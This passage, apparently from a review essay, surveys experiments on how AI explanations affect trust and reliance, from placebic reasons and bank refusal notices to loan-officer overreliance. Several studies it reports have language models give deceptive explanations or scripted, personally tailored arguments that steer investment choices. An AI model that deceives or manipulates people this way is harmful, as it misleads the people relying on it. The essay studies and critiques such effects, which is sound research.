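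Some early researchers openly sought acceptance, and Ye and Johnson (1995) named it in their title, *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. An expert system is a program that reasons from rules written by specialists. Ye and Johnson showed 20 practising auditors the output of a simulated one and measured how much explanations changed the auditors' belief in its conclusions. The explanations listed the rules the program had applied, described its overall strategy, or justified a rule by giving the reasoning behind it. Justifications were the most persuasive. But the measure goes up whenever an auditor accepts a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right.

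Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) ran a similar experiment with films in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*. They used MovieLens, a website that predicts how much someone will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. They showed 78 users 21 ways of explaining a recommendation and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to see the film given each one. A simple bar chart of similar users' ratings did best, and several explanations did worse than none. A statement that MovieLens had predicted correctly 80% of the time in the past did almost as well as the chart. That statement may be good evidence about MovieLens, but the site could attach it to any film, much as the bank could send its reassuring notice to any applicant.

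Bilgic and Mooney (2005) objected, in *Explaining Recommendations*, that a test like this rewards good advertising. Someone who buys a book because of an explanation and then dislikes it has reason to ignore the next recommendation. They distinguished promotion, which gets people to take an item, from satisfaction, which depends on people judging correctly whether they will like it. To measure the difference, they had participants rate a recommended book after seeing only the explanation, with the title and author hidden, and rate it again after looking at the book itself. (Reading whole books would have taken too long, so participants read the book's page on Amazon.) The measure is

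*d* = rating from the explanation − rating after looking at the book.

If *d* is positive on average, the explanation oversells. But *d* can average zero even when the explanation doesn't help people predict which books they will like. Suppose people rate every book 3 out of 5 based on the explanation, then rate half the books 5 and the other half 1 after looking at them. So Bilgic and Mooney also checked whether the two ratings rose and fell together.

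Bar charts of other users' ratings, the format that worked best at MovieLens, led people to overrate books. People judged books more accurately when the explanation listed the words in a book's description that matched their tastes, or the past ratings of their own that had most influenced the recommendation.

Under this approach, an explanation persuades if it raises the first rating, and it informs if the first rating predicts the second. A bank could test its refusal notices the same way, by asking applicants how fair the refusal seemed after they read the notice and again after they saw their full record. A woman whose file contains somebody else's missed payments might rate the refusal as fair after reading a reassuring notice, then rate it lower after seeing the file.

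### The copying machine

Weller's worry about deployers who soothe users with empty explanations goes back to an experiment in a New York university library. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes how an experimenter approached 120 people just as they were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", and others heard an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copying machine. Langer and colleagues called the empty reason "placebic".

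| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Big favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, and big if the experimenter had more. For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script of saying yes when someone asks for a favour and gives a reason. For a big favour, people seem to have paid attention to what the reason was, and the empty one worked no better than giving no reason.

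The famous gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of only five people, a small number to rest so much on. Langer and colleagues got a statistically significant result by comparing the people who heard no reason with everyone who heard a reason of either kind. A standard exact test comparing only the 15 who heard no reason with the 15 who heard the empty one gives a probability of about 0.08 that chance alone would produce a gap that large, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. One of the two experimenters also knew the study's hypothesis.

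The same researchers also tested written requests, which are closer to a refusal notice. They posted a pointless five-question survey with a covering letter that had no letterhead. Among physicians, 55% returned the survey when the letter took a familiar form (a signed request or an unsigned demand), compared with 32% when it took an unfamiliar one (a signed demand or an unsigned request). Among people picked at random from the telephone directory, 20% returned it with the familiar form and 37% with the unfamiliar one. Langer and colleagues suggested afterwards that different people are used to different kinds of letter.

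Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, partially replicated the copying machine study. In the first of four studies, with 82 people, fewer agreed to the experimenter's request when the reason given was something the experimenter could control than when it was not, so people were responding to the content of the reason and not only to its form. The original result is much more widely known than this qualification. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reported 1,514 citations of the original study, including uncritical ones in journals on retailing and management.

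It isn't obvious which row of the table a refused loan applicant belongs in. She has a lot to lose, which suggests the row for the big favour, where empty reasons failed. But the bank only wants her to do nothing, which is easy, whereas writing to the review office takes an afternoon. If people start to think only when complying takes effort, as Langer and colleagues proposed, they may scrutinise a refusal notice less than its importance deserves. The experiment can't settle this because the favour with higher stakes also took more effort.

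### Empty explanations from software

Four decades later Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea with a mock-up of an app. They asked 30 people to use it to plan a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For each meal the app recommended one option and two alternatives, and for lunch it recommended a salad. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got real ones, which described how the app used age, weight and height to work out calorie needs and how certain it was. The other ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

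| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Strongly agreed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt they understood the processing after reading sentences that didn't describe it. The four of them who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes.

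Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, and they noted that all the participants had a background in information technology. Another problem is that the supposedly empty explanation for the meals told people that they would do best with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the claim that they would do best with that meal bears directly on whether to override the mother's tastes. The four choices of salad may therefore owe more to that claim than to the empty reason.

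Eiband and colleagues suggested that researchers who test explanations should compare them with an empty explanation as well as with none. Without the empty explanation, researchers who find that real explanations raise trust can't tell whether the content caused the increase. A bank could use the same comparison to test whether its itemised notice informs anyone.

Poor explanations can also lower people's trust in an AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers with the help of an AI's prediction. Some also received explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who got no explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated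 an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human reader. Perhaps people can judge such explanations against their own ideas about songs and pictures, while few can work out a calorie target in their heads. If so, empty explanations are least risky for a deployer when the recipient knows least, which is roughly the position of someone reading a refusal letter.

An AI can be more persuasive when it doesn't give its reasons. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a mathematical model of an expert who disagrees with an AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks a scan is clear but the AI reports cancer. Either the AI has detected something she missed, or both have seen the same marks and interpreted them differently. With invented numbers, suppose she would put the chance of cancer at 90% in the first case and 30% in the second, and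 that she changes her diagnosis above 50%. If the AI shows its reasons, she changes her diagnosis only when she missed something. If it hides them and she thinks both explanations equally likely, she puts the chance at 60% and changes her diagnosis every time. The model assumes a perfectly rational expert, and in some versions her decisions improve when the AI hides its reasons. Still, the result gives an organisation that wants agreement a motive to explain less.

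### Arguments written by language models

The empty reasons above seem crude next to the fluent, specific arguments a language model can write for almost any conclusion. People may take such an argument for an explanation, though it isn't one in the strict sense, because it may have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. About half saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false". The rest also saw a reason, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3, an early language model, and selected for quality. About half of the verdicts were deceptive, meaning they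 labeled a true headline false or a false one true.

Deceptive labels without reasons raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding reasons increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the label alone accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases.

The evidence for the finding in the title, that deceptive explanations moved people more than honest ones, is weaker. Danry and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance. They measured how far ratings moved in either direction, and deceptive explanations moved them 0.40 points further than honest ones for true headlines and 0.29 points further for false ones. But somebody who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point when an honest explanation confirms it, and can move down three when a deceptive one contradicts it. This may account for some of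 the difference. The honest explanations also weren't very good. One supported a true headline about President Biden's approval ratings by citing a poll on "the vice presidents job approval rating".

Participants were somewhat critical, since deceptive explanations for false headlines raised belief about 0.35 points less when the reason didn't logically support the verdict. But people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected than anyone else.

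The effect also depends on the subject. An earlier version of the research, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), includes a parallel experiment with trivia. There deceptive labels had even larger effects than they did for headlines, and adding a reason made no significant difference. (The example it gives of a trivia item is unfortunate. It classes "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange, so anyone whom that explanation persuaded had learned something.)

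In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life that needed only common sense, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, they picked the correct answer and a wrong one, and had the language model GPT-4o argue for and against each. The arguments added no facts about the situation. For example, one argument for the bedroom was that it is private, and one against it was that many people share theirs. Paid raters then judged how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 new ratings with 1,000 that other people had given earlier without seeing any arguments.

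For the 50 questions about social situations, the average ratings were as follows.

| What the raters saw | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| An argument for the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| An argument against it | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating whether or not it was correct. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but, oddly, lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone bothers to argue that an obvious answer is plausible, listeners start to doubt that it is obvious. A bank that argues at length for a sound refusal might raise doubts in the same way.

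The last column best shows whether the arguments informed people or only persuaded them. Without arguments, raters scored correct answers well above wrong ones. Every kind of argument narrowed this gap, including the even-handed pair. On the other 50 questions, which covered general knowledge of everyday things, the gap also fell, from 1.94 to between 1.05 and 1.46. So the arguments changed people's ratings but left them worse at telling good answers from bad.

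### Influence that trust ratings miss

An experiment with personalised investment advice suggests that asking people what they think of an AI system can entirely miss how it affects them. Most organisations that want to know the effect rely on asking. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 Americans with some experience of the stock market rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments. Each participant then discussed the ranking with an AI for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again. The researchers chose companies that a sensible investor could put in any order. They fixed the AI's ranking in advance, regardless of what the participant thought, and told the AI to present it as its own judgement.

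For half the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances and values, such as their job, income, household and stage of life. It used the same facts about the companies and pushed its ranking just as firmly with everyone. Of the 120 people who got tailored arguments, 71 (59.2%) changed their ranking, compared with 42 (35.0%) of the other 120. The tailored group's final rankings were also closer to the AI's. Matching the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no clear effect.

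Participants then rated the AI's response quality, correctness, intelligence and likeability, how far they trusted its performance and its morals, and whether they would use it again. Rahman and colleagues detected no difference on any of these seven ratings. A later check suggested that any effects on six of them were small, and that likeability, if anything, fell. The only rating that clearly changed was how much people felt the AI had influenced them, which rose from 4.46 to 5.20 out of 7. Participants noticed the influence but still moved towards the AI's position, and those who had disagreed with it most at the start moved furthest. They had the most room to move, but they also thought its advice less correct than others did.

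Tailoring the arguments did not affect every measure. Participants also rated how likely they would be to invest in each company, and these ratings shifted towards the company the AI argued for by the same amount with or without tailoring. Participants had no real money at stake and gave their second ranking straight after the conversation.

The researchers instructed the AI to remind people from time to time that the decision was theirs, because earlier work had linked such reminders to lower resistance. The reminder was true, but it was also part of a script for changing people's minds. A promise of accountability, such as a line about the right to appeal in a refusal letter, could serve the same purpose.

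Professional knowledge may not protect people from misleading explanations either. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that such explanations could increase the trust that experts in law and criminal justice placed in a biased model.

### Intention, and whether people were right to be persuaded

In all these experiments a researcher chose the wording and compared the groups, so the wording is a fair explanation for any difference between them, though small samples make it less certain. The experiments don't show why a bank words its letters as it does. A bank might try several drafts, keep the one that gets the fewest complaints, and end up with the reassuring notice without anyone there intending to mislead.

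It is also hard to show that people were wrong to be persuaded. Letting a stranger with five pages go first is sensible whatever reason she gives, and there was no correct ranking of the three drug companies. The experiments on headlines, trivia and common sense did have correct answers, but the researchers deliberately supplied arguments for the wrong side about as often as for the right one.

A working system would not be wrong that often. If a bank's model gets 95% of its refusals right and its letters persuade every refused applicant, the bank can truthfully say that its explanations mostly lead people to correct beliefs, even though the other 5% have accepted a wrong decision.

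## Experiments on whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad

A bank can also show explanations to the loan officer who makes the final decision. If the system wrongly recommends refusing an applicant, the officer may be the last person who can stop the mistake. An explanation might help him notice the mistake, or it might just make him more comfortable accepting the recommendation. Researchers usually test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it.

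### Why more reliance is not better reliance

Suppose the officer can only approve or refuse, and the system recommends one or the other. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right, *r*1 the share of right recommendations he follows, and *r*0 the share of wrong ones he follows. With only two options, he makes the right decision whenever he rejects a wrong recommendation. So

accuracy = *a*·*r*1 + (1 − *a*)·(1 − *r*0)

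His overall reliance, meaning how often he follows the system whether it is right or wrong, is *a*·*r*1 + (1 − *a*)·*r*0. In this invented example, the system is right 70% of the time, and the bank starts adding explanations to the system's recommendations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (*r*1) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (*r*0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
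| Overall reliance | 0.71 | 0.855 |
| Accuracy | 0.71 | 0.705 |

The officer follows the system much more often and makes slightly worse decisions. When the system is wrong about an applicant, the chance that the officer overrules it falls from 50% to 25%.

Accuracy can mislead too. If the system were right 95% of the time, the same changes in *r*1 and *r*0 would raise the officer's accuracy from 78.5% to about 86.8%, though the officer would still catch only half as many of the system's errors as before. An experimenter has to look at *r*1 and *r*0 separately to learn whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

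### What trust ratings leave out

Much of the research on explainable AI grew out of a programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, launched in 2016. DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a critical position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), describes user trust as the programme's central objective. Researchers can easily overlook whether that trust is appropriate, because questionnaires can measure how much people trust a system but not whether their trust is warranted.

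Atf and Lewis found a weak correlation between explainability and trust, but the correlation doesn't distinguish deserved trust from undeserved trust. It was 0.196 (0.194 elsewhere in the paper), so explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation would be positive if explanations made people trust both good and bad systems more, but it could be close to zero if they made people trust good systems more and bad ones less, as DARPA wanted.

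Atf and Lewis also say they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they describe 30 of their 90 studies as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those 30 may have reported statistics as well, but Atf and Lewis don't explain how they got a correlation from interviews.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured how people responded to right and wrong advice. They concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. Someone may distrust a system and still have to follow it. In 20 of the experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice and could then change it. Without that first answer, an experimenter can't tell whether the advice persuaded someone or they would have given the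 same answer anyway.

### Reliance rises on wrong advice too

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an influential early study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), participants either judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They had advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

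Language models can now write much more fluent explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested these on 320 people. GPT-4o predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course, and was right roughly 70% of the time. Each participant made 20 such predictions while seeing GPT-4o's, and learned after each one whether they had been right. A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction. The others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

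Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to raise reliance and lower accuracy, but they detected no difference in accuracy between the groups. Reliance rose most clearly with the neutral explanations, the only ones that produced a statistically significant increase over the prediction alone. It tapered off with the extreme ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. A deployer that wants its staff to go along with a system may therefore do best with a neutral explanation, which is also what an honest deployer would write.

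An exploratory analysis suggests why accuracy stayed flat. People who saw only the prediction followed GPT-4o more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations seemed to weaken this discernment, because reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Marusich and colleagues chart this pattern but report no statistical test of it. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive explanation, but that difference could easily be chance.

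In another experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations increased how often people either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on how often people followed the AI did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against interpreting the gain as better discernment. If a system is usually right, people will make better decisions just by following it more often.

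*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations outperformed both when the people were better at the task than the AI, perhaps because those people were better at judging when to overrule it. Showing explanations made no clear difference. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, so most tested much weaker systems than those of 2026.

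### Whether people read the explanation, and what they stop looking at

An explanation can't help people who don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found, partly by accident, that many participants didn't. They asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with suggestions from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. To catch inattentive participants, they hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction.

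People weren't simply being lazy, since the instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first answer and they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, they spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This is a problem when a person and a system make the same mistake. If somebody else's missed payments are mistakenly recorded in an applicant's file, a loan officer who has read them will already favour refusal, so he'll barely glance at an explanation that cites them.

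The AI's explanations were feature attributions, which Spillner and colleagues presented as highlighted data, a bar chart or text. Text led the most people to change their answers, although all three formats carried the same information. The table shows how often people who read the text dropped their first answer when the AI disagreed with it.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People new to AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
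| People with some experience of AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

Spillner and colleagues analysed 283 people and found that the text swayed those new to AI almost as often when it led them into a mistake as when it corrected one. Experienced people were better at telling good advice from bad, but rejected about half of the good corrections. They present these figures as exploratory and did not run a test for the subgroups.

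People may not learn much from a system's past mistakes either. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants were as easily persuaded by a language model that had been wrong in each of the last four rounds as by one that had been right in all of them. Reliance fell to roughly chance only among people who were already very confident in their own answer and had received feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful.

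Explanations might also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had 16 hospital staff wear eye-tracking glasses while they considered a system's suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person judged six suggestions without explanations and six with short ones, such as "reduction of overstaffing". With explanations, the median share of time they spent looking at the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the suggestions and explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. They accepted almost the same number of suggestions either way, about four and a half out of six, and felt no more confident with explanations, though most of their comments about them were favourable.

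Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the explanations reassured people and replaced checking, much as placebic explanations do. That may be right, but the eye tracking can't establish it. Extra text takes time to read, so the plan's share of attention would fall somewhat even if people checked it just as carefully. Average time on the plan did drop, from 124 seconds to 104, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. The researchers also didn't measure whether the suggestions were good, so we don't know whether anyone accepted a bad one.

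The same staff had trouble with a more candid disclosure, which showed how uncertain the system's forecasts were. Their average confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when they saw it, but the drop may not have reflected healthy caution, because many of them misread the display. Asked which day's forecast was the most uncertain, they often picked the day when the shaded band peaked instead of the day when it was widest.

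### Making people think first, and making checking cheap

One response is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs, which made people either decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or click to ask for it. People using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who got a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could therefore reject the designs that best protect people from the AI's errors.

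Asking people to decide before they see the advice is one of the few approaches that Raees and Papangelis list as having improved reliance. They found no effect for feature attributions. However, Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people took over their first answer, the less likely they were to change it, and they ask whether deciding first also makes people reject good advice.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain from it. An explanation should then reduce reliance on wrong advice when it makes checking easier. They tested this with mazes for which an AI suggested the exit. Finding the way out of a hard maze takes effort, but people can easily follow a highlighted route and see that it is wrong if it crosses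 a wall. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice in hard mazes but did little in easy ones, where people could check the answer just as quickly without them. Raising the reward for a correct answer also reduced reliance on wrong advice.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents this result and that of Bansal and colleagues as conflicting, but both could depend on how easily the explanation let people check the advice. A line through a wall shows that the route is wrong, but a list of the words that made a review seem positive doesn't tell people whether the review is positive.

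Recent results on LSAT questions are more encouraging than those of 2021. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support:

| | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong ones | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction with the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
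| Prediction with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. The AI's accuracy, calculated from the figures, was 60%, and people who saw these explanations scored more than 12 percentage points higher. The explanations may have helped because an LSAT answer follows from a short passage, so a reader can check each step of the argument against the text. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions.

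Links to sources can also make checking easier. Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models tended to increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on the wrong ones, according to *PaperTrail* (2026). But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that few people inspect the evidence behind the links. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that Kim and colleagues also found that explanations and sources could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. That would be a problem in a loan office, where a follow-up question might expose an error.

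### Two favourable results from 2026

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some got no explanations, and the others got feature attributions, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. An ordinary counterfactual gives one altered value, whereas an interval counterfactual gives a range. For example, an AI might have valued a house at €50,000 less if its living area had been between 90 and 100 square metres.

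People with interval counterfactuals came closer to the true prices than people with no explanation. Later, when they had to choose between the AI's estimate and their own, they chose the AI's more often. The other two kinds of explanation had no significant effect on either measure. According to the paper's summary, intervals were clearly superior to the other explanations, but the differences among the three kinds were not significant.

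Better estimates are a benefit, but they don't show that people could tell good advice from bad. The AI was generally more accurate than the participants, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to copy its prices would also have reduced their errors. People shown intervals were no better than anyone else at predicting the AI's price for a new house. They also no longer chose the AI more often than the others did once Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten facts about each house. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to vary the AI's accuracy to find out whether the extra trust was warranted.

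Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole in simulated cases. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The researchers measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates. This gap was largest when people decided alone, smaller when they had the recommendation, and smallest when they also had the chart.

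| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average racial gap in accuracy, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

The last row is a rough calculation that does not appear in the paper. It assumes a person who treats both groups alike and is right 60% of the time. With only four decisions for each group, such a person will often do better on one group by luck, but this gap tends to shrink as the number of decisions grows. The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, so the improvement may come entirely from the rising number of decisions. Daish and colleagues report simulating this problem before the experiment and finding no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation.

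Even if the gaps did shrink, the chart could not have helped by informing people, because Daish and colleagues drew the bias figures from a random-number generator and made the advice right exactly half the time. They did this so that they could control both. At best, the chart reminded people to think about racial bias. That might be worth doing, but a bank or a court could get the same effect from a chart that revealed nothing about its system.

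### When an error shows

In the mazes and the LSAT questions, the explanations that helped people catch errors were ones they could check against the evidence in front of them. They could see whether a route crossed a wall or whether an argument fit the passage. An explanation that looks equally sensible whether the advice is right or wrong can make people rely on the advice more or less, but it doesn't help them decide which advice to reject.

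A feature attribution in a loan office can easily fail this test. "Missed payments lowered the score" accurately describes what the system did, but it reads the same whether the payments were the applicant's or somebody else's. To find the mistake, the loan officer needs information from outside the model, such as the date of birth on the original credit record. An explanation that showed this date next to the one on the application would let the officer check in seconds. But the officer would have no reason to check if the system agreed with the officer's own first impression.

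This account fits the results, but apart from the maze experiments, few of these studies directly varied how much effort it took to check the AI's advice. The studies also differed in many other ways, including how good the AI was and how much the participants knew.

### The people who bear the errors

These experiments test advice users, who are rarely the people harmed when the advice is wrong. A participant who misjudged a parole case lost nothing, and nobody stayed in prison as a result. The four nurses in the scheduling study come closest to being decision subjects, since plans of this kind determine when they work, but the plan in the study used fictitious names. Most participants weren't typical advice users either. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation.

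The formula for accuracy also treats all errors alike. A bank may lose money on a loan it wrongly approves, while an applicant it wrongly refuses goes without a loan she should have had. A bank that tuned its explanations to reduce its own losses could improve its officers' decisions by that measure and still wrongly refuse more applicants.

Results from officers also don't carry over directly to applicants. A line about missed payments that is of no use to the officer may be all the applicant needs, because she knows her own payment history.

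## Experiments with people who receive an unfavourable decision

In a smaller group of experiments, participants take the place of a refused applicant or judge a refusal that someone else received. Most measure only how fair participants think the decision is. One also varied whether the decision was just, so it can show whether an explanation leads to more complaints when the decision is unjust.

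### A refused loan, with and without a sexist rule

In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 800 people from a consumer panel to imagine that a bank's AI system had refused them a loan. In the scenario, they had asked for €1,500 over 26 months, had worked for five years and owned a car. These details came from a real woman's entry in the same 1,000 German credit records that Freiesleben and colleagues used. John-Mathews chose her because a model trained on the records refused her but would have accepted her if she had been a man.

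For half the participants, the model took sex into account, and "Gender: Female" appeared in the list of information it used. For the other half, the model ignored sex and the list left it out. Each half contained four groups of 100 people:

- One group got no explanation beyond the list.
- One got a table showing how many points each input earned and how many the bank required. In the sexist version, men earned 39 points for their sex and women 37.
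- One got a bar chart of Shapley values.
- One got two counterfactuals. The bank would have lent if the applicant had asked for between €3,000 and €4,000, or had agreed to repay within 12 months.

(The first counterfactual is bizarre, since it tells someone who was refused €1,500 that she could have had twice as much.)

Participants then rated the decision, could comment on it freely, and said whether they wished to contest it.

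| | Wished to contest: sexist rule | Wished to contest: no sexist rule | Critical comment: sexist rule | Critical comment: no sexist rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 58% | not reported | 55% | not reported |
| Points table | 55% | 39% | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley values | 66% | 43% | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactuals | 37% | 20% | 38% | 39% |

John-Mathews uses "denunciatory power" to mean the extra criticism an explanation draws when the decision is unjust. Measured by critical comments, it was 16 percentage points for the points table, 11 for Shapley values and −1 for counterfactuals. John-Mathews credits only Shapley values with significant denunciatory power, because they lowered ratings of fairness and trust in the sexist case, but the points table's effect on comments was also statistically significant (p = 0.02).

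### Why a firm would keep the explanation that hides the injustice

Developers increasingly choose explanations by trying several on users and keeping the one that does best. John-Mathews argues that this procedure selects against denunciatory power. When the rule was sexist, only the counterfactuals drew significantly less criticism than no explanation at all, so a bank that prefers fewer complaints would keep them. They were also the explanation that drew no more criticism for a sexist refusal than for an ordinary one. The bank could therefore end up hiding the sexist rule without intending to, or even knowing that the rule exists.

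This is a stronger version of Herman's worry that developers who tune explanations to user ratings drift towards what users already believe. But John-Mathews compares the explanations only on sexist refusals, whereas a bank would try them on its ordinary mix of cases. Let *b* be the share of people who complain about a just refusal, *D* the denunciatory power of the explanation, and *q* the share of refusals that are unjust. The bank then sees

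complaint rate = *b* + *qD*

If 5% of refusals are unjust, the share of critical comments is 35.8% with the points table and about 39% with counterfactuals, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A bank that wanted fewer critical comments would therefore keep the points table, which has the most denunciatory power as measured by comments. Counterfactuals would draw fewer critical comments only if more than about 24% of refusals were unjust.

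The result is different if the bank counts people who wish to contest. At the same 5%, the rates are about 40% for the points table, 44% for Shapley values and 21% for counterfactuals, and counterfactuals give the lowest rate whatever the mix. Formal challenges cost a bank more than critical remarks do, so it would probably use this measure. John-Mathews's conclusion then holds for a slightly different reason. The bank would choose counterfactuals because they make people less likely to want to contest, including people with good reason to complain. Of the people whom the sexist rule refused, 63% had no wish to contest after reading counterfactuals, compared with 34% after seeing Shapley values.

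### How far to trust the figures

The drop in critical comments from 55% to 38% is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the drop in the wish to contest from 58% to 37% is not, according to the paper's own test (p = 0.1). This is odd because the second drop is larger and the groups are the same size. A standard comparison of the two shares for the second drop, with 100 people in each group, gives p ≈ 0.003. John-Mathews may have compared average answers on the five-point scale instead of the shares who agreed, but this is not stated in the paper.

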